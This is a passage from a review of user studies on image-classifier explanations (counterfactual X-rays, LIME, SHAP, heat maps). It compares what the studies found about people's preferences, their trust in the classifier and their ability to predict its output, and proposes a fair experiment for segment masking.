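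Mertes and colleagues also had to choose between small changes and visible ones. They wanted changes that people without medical training could see, so their training objective pushes the classifier's two scores to 0 and 1, although they note that a target such as 0.49 and 0.51 would keep the image closer to the boundary. When the medical study later applied their method to brain scans, every image exceeded the limit on both pixel-based distances. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to find the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, but their method was meant to produce visible changes.

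The right balance depends on the user. A developer auditing a classifier needs to know that a small, meaningless patch can change a diagnosis, even if the image looks odd. A patient who wants to know what the classifier treats as pneumonia will probably learn more from an exaggerated picture. Mertes and colleagues expect that experts would find their images overdone.

### Which explanations people prefer

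Fewer than a third of papers on counterfactual methods included any evaluation by users, and only about 7 percent compared different methods, according to a survey that Delaney and colleagues cite. The evaluations measure different things. People may prefer one explanation to another, or feel that they understand the classifier, without being able to predict what it will do.

To test which explanations people prefer, Rashid and colleagues showed 20 people four photographs each, with explanations from four methods, and asked them to rank the explanations by how much they helped in understanding the classifier's prediction.

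| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 6% | 3.24 |

The differences were too large to attribute to chance, and suggest that people prefer regions that follow the shapes in the picture over Partition SHAP's rectangles. But the participants did not have to predict anything, so the study cannot show whether they understood the classifier better. They could see where the flamingo or ladybug was, and may have preferred the map that outlined it most neatly. The study also did not include a counterfactual explanation.

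### Whether people can predict the classifier

Mertes and colleagues measured preference, trust and prediction separately. They recruited 122 people online and analysed the answers of 118, few of whom had experience in health care. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three types of explanation: counterfactual X-rays from their generator, LIME's five most important segments, or heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays, six that the classifier had labelled correctly and six that it had labelled incorrectly, so knowing the right diagnosis was not enough to predict the classifier's label. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or added the highlighting. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's label, and then saw the label it had given.

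The table gives the advantage of the counterfactual group in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Measure | Compared with LIME | Compared with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the classifier | not significant | 0.58 |

The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, but was much worse at predicting its output. Trust is therefore a poor measure of understanding. The counterfactual group was also more confident in its predictions, but only when they were correct.

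The prediction result is less decisive than it looks, because the counterfactual X-ray strongly hinted at the classifier's label. It almost always belonged to the opposite class, so if moving the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier had probably labelled the original healthy. LIME's segments showed which regions influenced the label but did not hint at the label itself. The counterfactual group still had to learn that cloudy lungs meant "pneumonia", and the written descriptions suggest that they did. People in the other two groups often mentioned places, such as the abdomen or the spine, when the label depended mainly on cloudiness. A test on new X-rays without explanations would have shown how much of the counterfactual group's advantage remained.

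Studies of simpler data have used such tests, with mixed results. Delaney and colleagues describe one study in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict the decisions of a simulated app that advised on drinking and driving. In another study, on insulin treatment, counterfactual explanations did no better than no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

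The other image studies that Delaney and colleagues review are weak or mixed:

- Goyal and colleagues' study had 26 participants, who learned to tell bird species apart. Accuracy was 77.8 percent with counterfactual regions, 74.3 percent with ordinary importance regions and 71.1 percent without an explanation. These differences reached confidence levels of only 87 and 51 percent, far below the usual 95.
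- Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw common objects for a classifier. When it misidentified a drawing, seeing other drawings of the intended object improved people's understanding, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not.
- Akula and colleagues compared their counterfactual method, CoCoX, with nine alternatives, including LIME. It came out best, but the test with experts had only 20 participants for ten groups, or two people per method.

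Experts need a different test because they already have an opinion about the diagnosis. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, once with attribution maps and once with an animated counterfactual. Greater confidence is an improvement only when the classifier is right, and an explanation that also makes wrong predictions more convincing could do harm in a clinic.

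### How people make counterfactuals themselves

Delaney and colleagues reversed the usual experiment and asked people to produce the explanations. In the main study, 42 participants saw handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a 5 labelled "3". They used a digital pen and eraser to help the classifier label each digit correctly. One group was also told to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot study with five people used simple drawings of objects. Four counterfactual methods then corrected the same errors.

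People made more than minimal edits. Their changes were larger than the programs' and brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that many methods are designed to produce the wrong kind of counterfactual.

The results are good evidence about how people correct an image, but weaker evidence about which explanations they would find useful. Participants could not see where the classifier's boundary lay, so drawing a clear 5 was the safest way to complete the task. They also never had to choose between a minimal edit and a more typical digit, or use either to predict what the classifier would do. Someone who draws a full correction could well learn more from a program's smaller one.

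### What is missing for segment masking

None of these studies shows whether people learn more from masked segments or from SHAP. As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared evidence counterfactuals with SHAP attributions on images by testing how well people predict the classifier's output.

The results for generated images may not carry over to segment masking. Mertes and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to pneumonia changing the texture of the lungs, which a generated X-ray can show getting cloudier or clearer. A masked segment only shows where the relevant texture was. In that respect, an evidence counterfactual resembles the five segments that LIME highlighted, and participants shown those segments did badly. Unlike masking LIME's segments, masking an evidence counterfactual is certain to change the class, and the reader also learns the new class, but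 nobody knows how much this would help. Masking may work better where the class depends on a distinct object or part, such as the medal ribbons on a uniform.

A fair experiment would use the same photographs, segments and fill for both methods. One group would see evidence counterfactuals with the resulting class, another would see SHAP values, and a third would see only the predicted class. All three would then predict the classifier's behaviour on new images, with no explanations shown. Asking whether masking a certain segment would change the label favours counterfactuals, and asking which of two photographs has the higher class score favours SHAP, so the test would need both kinds of question.
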